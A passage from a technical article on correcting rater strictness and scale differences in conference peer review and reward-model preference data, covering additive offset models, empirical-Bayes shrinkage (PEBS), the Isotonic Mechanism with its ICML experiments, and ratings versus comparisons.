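For NeurIPS 2014, this produced the variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 given earlier. The last step computes each reviewer's expected offset given all the scores and subtracts it. The correction leaves the residual in place, so a reviewer's particular opinion of a paper still counts.

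The chairs also used the fitted model to plan their discussions. They drew 1,000 possible sets of corrected scores from it, accepted the top papers in each, and counted how often each paper got in. Papers with an estimated chance of acceptance between 10% and 90% formed a "grey area" that would take up most of the debate.

### What a conference gains

With offsets at only about 9% of the variance of a single score, a conference has little to gain from removing them. The reliability of an average of three reviews is

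$$\frac{1.28}{1.28+(0.24+1.27)/3} \approx 0.72,$$

and removing the offsets perfectly would raise it to

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28+1.27/3} \approx 0.75.$$

Adding a fourth reviewer without any correction would raise it to 0.77. Perfect calibration would therefore help less than one extra review per paper, but it would take far less of the reviewers' time.

In practice, with four papers per reviewer, the model can remove at most about 43% of the offset variance, which brings reliability to only about 0.73. For the papers that two committees both reviewed in 2014, *The NeurIPS Experiment* reports a correlation between the committees' average scores of 0.544 before calibration and 0.546 after. A sample of 166 papers is hardly large enough to distinguish a small gain from none, but the result rules out differences in reviewer strictness as a major reason for the committees' disagreement.

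Offsets may matter more in other tasks. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same kind of model to ratings of the reviews themselves. The ratio of offset variance to quality variance was 0.43 to 0.46 when the raters were reviewers, area chairs or outside evaluators, and 0.78 when they were the papers' authors, compared with 0.19 at NeurIPS 2014. The ratio for authors may partly reflect their feelings about the outcome, since an author pleased with a decision may rate all the paper's reviews highly, which would appear as leniency in the model.

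Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) are more skeptical of such models. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, they write that statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in real deployments, possibly because people's miscalibration is more complicated than the models assume. They add that organizers usually have no ground truth to check a model against. The additive model leaves out differences in slope. It also leaves out the possibility, which MacKay and colleagues acknowledge, that an assessor may be more generous on familiar topics.

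### Shrinkage and long records

How far should a correction go when a rater's record is short? Suppose a rater has scored $n$ items assigned at random, and that the rater's average differs from everyone's average by $d$. This difference is the true offset plus noise. If nobody else's scores reveal how good those items were, the noise has variance $V = (1.28+1.27)/n = 2.55/n$. Let $\tau^2 = 0.24$ be the variance of the true offsets across raters, and correct the rater's scores by a fraction $\omega$ of $d$. The expected squared error of the correction is

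$$(1-\omega)^2\tau^2 + \omega^2 V.$$

The first term is the part of the offset that remains, and the second is the noise that the correction adds. Setting the derivative with respect to $\omega$ to zero gives the shrinkage weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V} = \frac{n}{n+10.6}.$$

The table applies it to a rater whose scores average 1.5 points below everyone else's.

| Items scored | Weight | Added to each score | Typical remaining error |
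|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.42 | 0.11 |

The same 1.5-point gap is better evidence of strictness after 200 items than after 5. If each rater scored only 5 items, about one in twelve would be at least 1.5 points above or below the average, mostly by chance. With 200 items each, only about one in 350 would be, and almost all of the gap would be real strictness.

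The full model can do somewhat better because it also uses other raters' scores for the same items. If those scores determined the items' quality exactly, $V$ would fall to $1.27/n$, and the correction after 5 items would rise from 0.48 to 0.73. Combining a reviewer's records from several conferences would help more. Forty scores would give a weight of 0.79, but it is difficult to share these records without exposing who reviewed what.

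Random assignment is a strong assumption, because reviewers bid for papers and conferences match them by topic. A reviewer in a field with many weak submissions may therefore look strict. An annotation team creates the same problem if it sends the hardest prompts to its best annotators. Collecting more ratings from each person makes the estimate of their strictness more precise but does not remove this bias.

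If that condition holds, annotators with hundreds of ratings can be calibrated far better than conference reviewers. The numbers in the table are based on the NeurIPS variances, so they apply to these annotators only by analogy.

### PEBS: calibrating annotators' ratings

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage", tested shrinkage on preference data. "Empirical Bayes" means that the amount of shrinkage is estimated from the data. The main test used PRISM, whose participants rated responses in their own conversations from 0 to 100.

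The method starts with a single reward model trained on everybody's preferences. It then relates each person's ratings to the reward model's scores with a straight line:

$$s_{ij} = a_j\,\hat r_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of response $i$, $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score for it, $a_j$ is the rater's slope and $b_j$ the offset. At a slope of 10, the rating rises by 10 points when the reward rises by 1. After fitting each line by least squares, PEBS pulls the slope and the offset separately toward the population's values, using the shrinkage weight derived above. For the slope, the noise is

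$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j \operatorname{Var}_j(\hat r)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals, so the weight is small when a person has given few ratings or when the reward model gave that person's responses nearly equal scores.

Raj fitted the lines for 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each and measured how well the lines predicted held-out ratings.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Change |
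|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | Baseline |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 8.58% reduction in error has a 95% confidence interval of 7.59% to 9.42%. Most of the reduction comes from giving each rater a separate line, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. The error falls by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, to 23 points, so calibration explains only a small part of why ratings differ from the model's predictions.

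Most of the gain comes from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, against 0.74% for correcting slopes alone. The gain from offsets appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses. This gain therefore comes from learning who tends to give high or low ratings, and isn't evidence of the reward model's quality.

A high offset doesn't prove that a rater is lenient either. No two PRISM participants rated the same response, so the rater may be generous or may have had conversations that went better than the reward model predicted. Slopes are ambiguous too. Raj finds that differences in slope on PRISM mostly reflect differences in values, so a rater with a flat slope may care about something the reward model does not capture.

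The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when the lines were fitted to each person's earlier ratings and tested on later ones, and 5.88% when they were tested on an entire conversation left out of the fit. In the second test, P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, achieved 8.13% but needed extra computation for each prediction. Demographic information was a poor substitute for a rater's own record. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically significant relation to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

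PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to beat a single line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to break even. At around three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the single line. Shrinkage with the correct weight should never do worse on average, so the estimated weights are probably unreliable when each line is fit to so few ratings. Raj recommends using the population's line until a rater has given five ratings.

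Even at full size, PEBS improved predictions on average but made them worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). Shrinkage assumes that an unusual rater with a short record is probably more ordinary than the record suggests. This assumption works well on average but is wrong for people who really are unusual, and it can weaken minority views, which a later section discusses.

### Where the method transfers and where it fails

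On PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful responses were, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, slightly more than on PRISM. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made the predictions worse, so a developer can't assume that the simpler offset correction will be enough.

Raj gives a formula for deciding in advance whether calibration is worthwhile. Correcting the offset reduces the expected squared error by $\tau^2\omega$ per rater, and a small pilot is enough to estimate $\tau^2$ and $\omega$. The full formula, which includes the slope, predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets, including PRISM and PluriHarms.

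On MultiPref, where annotators compared two responses on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the ordinal scale, which violates the assumption that ratings are normally distributed. There may also have been less miscalibration to correct, since comparing two responses already removes the rater's general leniency. This failure matters for reward models because most preference data look more like MultiPref than like ratings out of 100.

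Educational testing offers a model designed for ordered categories. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries by people and by LLM judges. In the many-facet Rasch model, the odds of receiving category $c+1$ instead of $c$ are

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i-\rho_j-\delta_d-\tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the summary's quality, $\rho_j$ the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ the threshold between the two categories. The rater's severity does the work of the offset, but the steps between categories need not be equal. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted models of this family to hate-speech ratings from nine language models and found that they differed from human raters in severity and in their use of the scale. Replacing people with LLM judges therefore does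 not remove the need for calibration. The next section takes up scales that the straight line doesn't fit.

Calibration can also fail because of the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model. Raj trained several base models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with scores for five attributes, to predict how coherent a response was. Calibration reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated the five attributes as five raters, which makes this a test of numerical stability more than of calibrating people.

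In both failures, the reward model's predictions covered an unusually narrow range. This could explain the failures, since a slope is hard to estimate when the reward hardly varies, but Raj treats the link as an observation, not an established cause. When the same base models learned to predict verbosity instead, calibration again reduced the error on coherence by more than 40%. On PRISM and PluriHarms, with real annotators, it helped with all three reward models tested. Checking the spread of the predictions before fitting any lines would be a simple precaution.

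### Why a rater's ordering does not change

Calibration can improve the predicted ratings without improving a single choice between responses. If the reward model scores one response above another, so that $\hat r_1 > \hat r_2$, and the rater's slope is positive, then

$$a_j\hat r_1+b_j > a_j\hat r_2+b_j.$$

A line with a positive slope keeps any number of responses in the same order, so the highest-scoring response also stays the same. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% with both the population's line and PEBS. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one after shrinkage.

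The size of the gap between two responses does change, and this affects the Bradley-Terry loss. Raj reports a 5.7% improvement in this loss on held-out pairs, but the median change is near zero and a minority of users account for most of the gain. Raj links the gain to users with unusual offsets. But the offset cancels in the gap between two responses for the same rater, which is $a_j(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)$, so any improvement in this loss has to come from the slopes, even though offsets provide most of the gain in predicting ratings.

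The size of the reward also matters in reinforcement learning. In a test by Raj, training with an uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training with the corrected reward did not. But a smaller slope has much the same effect as a larger penalty for moving away from the original model, so rescaling the reward for everyone might have worked as well.

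Accuracy can change if developers apply the correction before training. Suppose one rater gives response A a 70 and another gives response B a 62. If the first rater's offset is 15 points above average and the second's is 5 points below, the corrected ratings are 55 and 67, so B now ranks higher. The proof does not cover this case, because it concerns one rater and a reward model that is already fixed. A model trained on the new label can rank other responses differently from one trained on the original label.

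Raj tried a version of this by relabelling PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected reward and then training new models on them using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

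These large gains may not come from calibration. The same person rated both responses in a PRISM pair, so the corrected reward ranks them as the uncorrected one does, unless the slope is negative. Relabelling therefore replaces the person's choice with the reward model's, which could help just by removing random errors. Relabelling the same pairs with the uncorrected reward would show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from calibrating the raters.

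## Ratings and rankings when scales are arbitrary

Correcting each rater's scores with an offset and a slope works only if raters' scales are roughly linear. One annotator may rate almost every response between 60 and 75 and save the 90s for exceptions, while another spreads good responses over the top half of the scale and gives every bad one a 10. No offset and slope will turn one of these scales into the other. A developer could fit a more flexible curve for each rater, but that requires many ratings from each one. The main statistical argument for collecting comparisons is that the shape of a rater's scale doesn't matter when the rater only chooses the better of two responses.

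### The case for comparisons

A comparison by one rater cancels that rater's offset, as the additive model showed, but it also copes with much stranger scales. Suppose rater $j$ turns quality $q$ into a score $f_j(q)$, where $f_j$ can be any function that always rises with quality. Then

$$f_j(q_A) > f_j(q_B) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad q_A > q_B.$$

The rater prefers the same item whatever the shape of $f_j$, so there is no need to estimate $f_j$. This works only if the same rater judges both items. If one rater scores A and another scores B, $f_1(q_A)$ can be higher or lower than $f_2(q_B)$ regardless of which item is better.

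The argument also depends on the order of responses being enough for the reward model's purpose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it is, because stretching or squeezing a reward does not change which response comes first. This is true for picking the best of 16 responses, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward also matters.

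### What a comparison does not remove

A rater's slope can still affect the choices, because it multiplies the quality gap between two items and so does not cancel as the offset does. Write $a_j$ for rater $j$'s slope, and suppose that the difference between the rater's errors on the two items follows a logistic distribution with scale $s_j$. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

$$\sigma\big(\beta_j (q_A - q_B)\big), \qquad \beta_j = \frac{a_j}{s_j}.$$

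We can call $\beta_j$ the rater's sharpness. It is low when the rater's errors are large compared with how much their scores respond to quality. If a rater stretches the scale, errors included, their sharpness and choices stay the same. At a quality gap of 1, a rater with a sharpness of 2 prefers the better response 88% of the time, and one with a sharpness of 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

The standard Bradley-Terry loss assumes that all raters have the same sharpness, which can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose responses A, B and C have qualities of 1, 0 and 3. Many raters with a sharpness of 2 compare A with B, and many with a sharpness of 0.5 compare C with B. The fitted rewards will place A 2 points above B and C only 1.5 points above B, so A ranks above C even though C is better. If the same mix of raters judged both pairs, C would come first. Developers who collect comparisons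 therefore still have a reason to assign pairs to raters at random.

A binary choice also loses the strength of the preference. The Bradley-Terry model estimates that strength from how often raters disagree, assuming that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. This is easiest with many judgments of the same items. Sun and colleagues point out that each of the 130 models on a public chatbot leaderboard took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, while a response in reward modelling typically appears in just one. A reward model therefore has to estimate the size of the gap from other, similar pairs.

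### Information in scores on unknown scales

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that raters' scores contain more than the order in which each rater puts the items, even if the raters' scales are completely unknown. They wanted a method that makes no assumptions about the scales, partly because correcting scores with too simple a model can backfire. They cite John Langford's experience as program chair of ICML 2012, where normalizing reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

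Their basic setting has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, and a coin flip decides who gets which. The reviewers' scales can be any increasing functions, and an adversary may choose both the scales and the items' true values. Because neither reviewer scores both items, there are no rankings, and a method that relies on them can do no better than random guessing.

Picking the item with the higher score can be no better than guessing when a different reviewer scores each item. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1, and that reviewer 1 reports them exactly while reviewer 2 adds 1. If a coin flip decides which reviewer scores which item, reviewer 2's item always gets the higher score but is the better item only half the time.

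Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scoring item for at least one combination of scores and reviewers. The adversary can then give both reviewers the same scale, chosen so that the better item always gets the higher of those two scores. The rule will be wrong for at least one of the two coin outcomes, and therefore at least half the time. No deterministic rule therefore beats guessing in every case.

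Wang and Shah get around this by adding chance to the rule. If the scores differ by $d$, their rule picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with} \quad w(d) = \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

A small gap leads to something close to a coin flip, and a large gap makes the higher score a strong favorite. To see why this works, let A be the better item. Its lead over B is $D_1$ if reviewer 1 scores A and $D_2$ if reviewer 2 does:

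$$D_1 = f_1(q_A) - f_2(q_B), \qquad D_2 = f_2(q_A) - f_1(q_B).$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$D_1 + D_2 = \big[f_1(q_A) - f_1(q_B)\big] + \big[f_2(q_A) - f_2(q_B)\big] > 0,$$

because each reviewer would have scored A above B. So either A leads both times, or it leads by more in one case than it trails in the other. The rule trusts larger gaps more, so it gains more when the scores point the right way than it loses when they mislead.

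For example, let A be worth 0.8 and B 0.3, with reviewer 2 again adding 1. If reviewer 1 scores A, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the rule picks A with probability 0.33. If reviewer 2 scores A, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks A with probability 0.80. On average, the rule picks A with probability 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The advantage is certain but can be tiny, because an adversary can compress both scales until every gap is close to zero. The rule also does worse than picking the higher score when the reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation by Wang and Shah in which both reviewers reported true values, the rule was wrong a little under 40% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer added 1, the rule was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the higher score.

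When half the reviewers score one of two items and half score the other, comparing the mean scores can be no better than guessing, however many reviewers there are, because one extremely generous reviewer can decide the result. Comparing medians fails for other choices of scales. Pairing up reviewers from the two halves, applying the randomized rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always beats guessing. The same idea works when each reviewer scores two items from a longer list. If the reviewers' comparisons leave the order of some items open, the scores can be used to order them slightly better than chance.

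Ratings can therefore contain information that rankings lack, because they help compare items that no single person compared. If one annotator has compared two responses, the theorem adds nothing for that pair. The theorem applies to preference data only by analogy, and Wang and Shah explicitly exclude crowdsourced tasks on which workers spend very little time, since those workers' scores may contradict their own rankings.

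### The Isotonic Mechanism

The ranking and the scores can also come from different people. Many researchers submit several papers to the same conference, and they have a view on which is best. The Isotonic Mechanism uses that view to adjust the reviewers' scores. An author ranks the papers before any reviews arrive, and the conference then looks for adjusted scores $r_i$ that stay as close as possible to the reviewers' average scores $y_i$ while respecting the author's order:

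$$\min_r \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\pi(1)} \ge r_{\pi(2)} \ge \cdots \ge r_{\pi(n)},$$

where $\pi(1)$ is the paper the author ranks first.

In ICML's example, four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks the third paper above the second and otherwise agrees with the reviewers' order. The smallest change that makes the scores fit this ranking is to replace the 7 and the 4 with their average, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If that average had conflicted with another paper's score, the procedure would have averaged that paper in as well. Averaging never changes the total, so an author can't use the ranking to raise all the scores at once.

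Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that the adjustment makes the scores more accurate overall if the author's order is correct. If the four papers' true qualities are 7.5, 5, 6 and 3, for example, the adjustment reduces the total squared error from 8.25 to 0.75.

### The ICML 2023 experiment

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on real submissions. Right after the deadline, they asked authors to rank their papers and told them the rankings would not affect any decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers, about 40% of all submissions.

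Nobody knows the papers' true quality, so the researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. Most papers have several authors, whose rankings may differ, so the researchers tested three ways of combining the rankings.

| Score | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
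| One review, unadjusted | 2.57 | – |
| Adjusted for each author, then averaged | 1.97 | 23.5% |
| Adjusted using the longest rankings first | 2.02 | 21.3% |
| Adjusted within groups of papers that share the same authors | 2.07 | 19.4% |

The other reviews are noisy too, and their noise adds equally to every error in the table. The drop of 0.60, from 2.57 to 1.97, is therefore a fair estimate of the improvement (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.69), but the percentages are too low. If all reviews are equally noisy and about two remain for each comparison, a single review's own error is about 1.7, and the best method removed roughly a third of it.

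A conference would gain less than that, because it decides on the average of three or four reviews, which contains less noise. Some of the gain may also come from replacing two noisy scores with their average, a form of shrinkage that doesn't depend on what authors know. For an author with two papers, even a random ranking would reduce the expected error if the review noise has a larger variance than the quality of that author's papers. Repeating the analysis with shuffled rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge contributes.

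The rankings predicted review scores, but only weakly. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 out of 10 and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50. For 42.2% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

Citations give stronger support for authors' rankings of their own papers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) reports that the papers authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Authors had also put 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations at the top of their lists. Higher-ranked papers had more citations even among papers with similar review scores, which suggests that authors know something their reviewers miss. But authors may also promote their favorite papers more, which would explain part of this pattern.

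### When honesty pays

Authors want high scores, so a conference that uses their rankings has to consider whether they will tell the truth. Su proves that an honest ranking maximizes an author's expected payoff under three assumptions:

- The author knows the true order of the papers.
- The errors in the review scores are exchangeable, which means that swapping them between papers would not change their joint distribution.
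- The payoff is a sum over papers of $U(r_i)$, where $U$ never decreases and is convex, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

Lying hurts the author because the author's utility is assumed to be convex. A false ranking conflicts with the reviews more often than a true one and so leads to more averaging, which pulls the author's scores together. Suppose two papers score 8 and 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a reversed one changes both to 6. The total is 12 either way, but if a score of $r$ is worth $r^2$ to the author, the total value falls from 80 to 72 when the author lies. Su defends the convexity assumption by pointing out that a talk draws only slightly more attention than a poster, while a best paper award greatly increases a paper's impact.

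Suppose the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6 and the author wants as many acceptances as possible. The reversed ranking gets both papers accepted, while the honest one gets only the first accepted. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, show that an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones can exploit this by ranking the outstanding paper last. If the scores are 9, 5.5 and 5.5, all three become 6.67 and are accepted.

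This objection is serious because most authors care mainly about acceptance. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in past ICLR and NeurIPS results that the chance of a best paper award is a convex function of the score, but the chance of acceptance is not, because it levels off once a paper is clearly above the threshold. They also prove that if each author may nominate only one paper for an award, honesty is optimal for any payoff that never falls as the score rises. The mechanism's guarantee is therefore much more convincing for awards than for acceptances.

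To decide acceptances, Zhang and colleagues propose reviewing each author's papers in the order the author gives. In the simplest version, the conference stops at the first rejection and rejects the remaining papers without reviewing them, so an author who puts a weak paper first risks the strong ones being rejected too. Authors then do best by ranking their papers honestly, as long as better accepted papers are worth at least as much to them as worse ones. In simulations based on ICLR data, more forgiving versions saved about 20% of the reviewing work with no loss in the total quality of accepted papers. Such a system would still reject some good papers because of another paper by the same author, which many authors would find hard to accept.

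Authors may also be unsure of the exact order of their papers. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) includes a version of the mechanism in which authors sort their papers into a few groups and rank only the groups.

The theorem does not cover other motives. An author may favor a paper because they are its first author, or rank a student's paper too high to help the student find a job. Conferences recur every year, so authors could learn by trial and error which rankings work in their favor. When Su and colleagues asked authors whether they would give the same ranking if it counted, only 59.4% said they probably would. In their 2026 rejoinder to critics, Su and colleagues accept these concerns but argue that an author has less to gain from manipulating a ranking that only draws an area chair's attention than from manipulating one that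 changes the score used in the decision.

Critics also called the mechanism unfair to people with few submissions. Only 24.3% of ICML 2023 authors submitted more than one paper, although 77.0% of papers had at least one such author. Longer rankings also reduce error more. The mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors who ranked two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17. Su and colleagues found that splitting long lists by topic and adjusting each part separately narrows this difference. The errors for the same two groups become 2.10 and 1.35, and the overall reduction stays at about 21%.

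### Flagging reviews at ICML 2026

ICML used the rankings cautiously in 2026. Authors with several submissions could rank them after the deadline, and the conference computed adjusted scores once the first reviews were in. Su and Su, who oversaw the policy as integrity chairs, explain that the organizers sorted papers into a few categories by how much the adjusted score differed from the original. Area chairs saw a paper's category and could recruit another reviewer or re-examine the existing reviews. They didn't see whether the score went up or down, so they couldn't tell whether the authors considered the paper underrated or overrated.

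ICML combines coauthors' rankings by adjusting the scores separately for each coauthor and averaging the results. Of three methods, this one reduced error the most in 2023. But Su and colleagues note that it does not generally preserve the guarantee of honesty, while the other two do under certain conditions. This weakness is easier to accept when the adjusted scores are used to flag papers than it would be if they were used to make decisions.

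A flag shows that authors and reviewers disagree, but not who is right. In a 2023 follow-up survey, authors named the papers whose reviews had surprised them most. The size of the adjustment identified 254 of these 322 papers, while the variance of the review scores identified 162. This result is less impressive than it looks because the adjustment is itself calculated from the authors' expectations.

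ICML 2026 is the first real test of how authors rank their papers when the rankings have consequences. It includes a randomized experiment on the effect of ranking length. In May 2026, Su and colleagues expected to report the findings later that year.

### Reviewer rankings

Annotators usually judge responses they did not write and have no stake in which one wins. This makes them more like reviewers than authors, so reviewers' rankings are a better guide to preference data than authors' rankings. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, propose using reviewers' rankings to adjust the scores, since adding the same amount to all of a reviewer's scores does not change how that reviewer ranks the papers.

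Each reviewer ranks only a few papers, so Wang and Shi combine these short lists into an overall ranking. They put the papers that never lose a comparison in the top tier, remove them, and repeat the process with the rest until no such papers remain. Within each tier, they order papers by average score. They then adjust the average scores to fit the overall ranking, as in the Isotonic Mechanism, and take the midpoint between the adjusted and original scores because the ranking is uncertain.

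They tested the method on 6,538 simulated papers, with author and submission counts modelled on ICML 2023. The table gives the root mean squared error for three ranges of reviewer offsets.

| Reviewers' offsets | Plain average | With reviewer rankings | With author rankings | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| Between −2 and 2 | 0.850 | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.709 |
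| Between −3 and 3 | 1.077 | 0.888 | 0.984 | 0.829 |

Reviewer rankings help when offsets are large but do slight harm when there are none, because they replace good averages with a noisier order. The simulated offsets, between −2 and 2, have a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, more than twice the 0.49 that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014. The gain at a real conference could therefore be much smaller. Author rankings may also work less well in practice than in the simulation, where authors always know the true order. The simulation compares rankings with plain averages, so it does not show whether they would beat the additive model, which also removes constant offsets. Wang and Shi call the method a heuristic without theoretical support.

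### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on preference data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

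The strength and direction of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. With only five points on the scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. Wang and colleagues also report that preferences calculated from the ratings worked less well for training Bradley-Terry models in early experiments.

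They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on ratings, on comparisons and on both. For the comparisons, they tried the standard Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that include the strength of preference $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version asks for a larger gap in reward when the preference is strong:

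$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The scaled version gives strong preferences more weight, as if they appeared in the data two or three times:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
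|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

A model trained only to predict the numerical helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% accuracy. This was better than training on comparisons that left out preference strength, and about as good as training on comparisons with the scaled loss. Adding comparisons to the ratings raised accuracy above 93.0% only with the scaled loss. Extrapolating from the ratings-only model through the combined model then raised accuracy to 94.1%.

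These differences are small. At an accuracy of 93%, sampling error on a benchmark of this size is about half a percentage point, so the test does not show that either format is better. It is fairly good evidence that ratings on an imperfect scale can be as useful as comparisons, and weaker evidence that combining them helps. The same people gave the ratings and the comparisons for each pair, so the gain from combining them can't come from additional raters.

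Wang and colleagues had also filtered the data heavily, which may have removed much of the disagreement that makes scales a problem. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three judgments were far apart, and another 22% on which the average showed no preference. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

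Ratings of preference strength can also be miscalibrated, because "much better" is itself a point on a rating scale. One annotator may use it for any clear winner, and another only when the losing response is useless. A loss scaled by preference strength would then give the first annotator's choices more weight, even if both saw the same difference in quality. Asking for strength recovers information that a binary choice throws away, but it also brings back some of the differences between raters that the comparison had removed.

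Ratings also have a fixed meaning that comparisons lack. Wang and colleagues note that their ratings model typically scores responses between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below some threshold. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and these are meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

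## Comparing scores from different pools of raters

A fixed rating scale helps only if everyone means the same thing by its numbers. Large conferences and annotation projects divide the work among separate pools of raters. Theory papers go to theorists, for example, and Korean prompts go to annotators who read Korean. Scores from two pools are comparable if both pools would, on average, give the same score to items of the same quality. The corrections for strictness described earlier can make scores comparable across pools only if something links the pools.

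### Two pools with nothing in common

Suppose pool 1 scores items A and B, pool 2 scores items C and D, and the pools share no raters. For simplicity, we assume the scores contain no random error.

| Item | Pool | Score | Quality if pool 2 is two points stricter | Quality if pool 2 got weaker items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

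Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. In the additive model, adding any constant to the quality of every item in pool 2 and subtracting it from the offset of every rater in pool 2 leaves each predicted score $q_i + b_j$ unchanged, so collecting more scores within each pool doesn't help. MacKay and colleagues state the general condition using a graph that links each rater to the items they scored. If the graph is connected, the scores determine all the qualities if the offsets are required to sum to zero. If the graph has separate parts, each part beyond the first adds another constant that the scores cannot determine.

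A single shared item connects the graph, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of the gap between the pools. Suppose one rater from each pool scores each of $n$ shared items, and raters within a pool are equally strict. With the residual variance of 1.27 from NeurIPS 2014, the estimated gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 1.27/n}$, which is 1.6 points with one shared item, 0.5 with ten and 0.16 with a hundred.

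A model that treats qualities and offsets as random draws, like the one for NeurIPS 2014, gives an answer even when nothing links the pools. Suppose each pool has 5 raters and 100 items, with three scores per item. With the 2014 variances, the model would attribute about three quarters of any gap between the pools' average scores to strictness and only a fifth to quality. It assumes that both pools' items come from the same distribution, so average quality over 100 items should hardly differ between pools. If a project manager sends the hardest prompts to pool 2, that assumption is false, and no one can tell from the scores.

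### Least Square Calibration

If raters also differ in slope, one shared item is not enough even when there is no random error. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, work out what is enough. In their model, reviewer $j$ perceives the quality of paper $i$ with an error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and turns the result into a score with an increasing function $f_j$. The method looks for the qualities, functions and errors that solve

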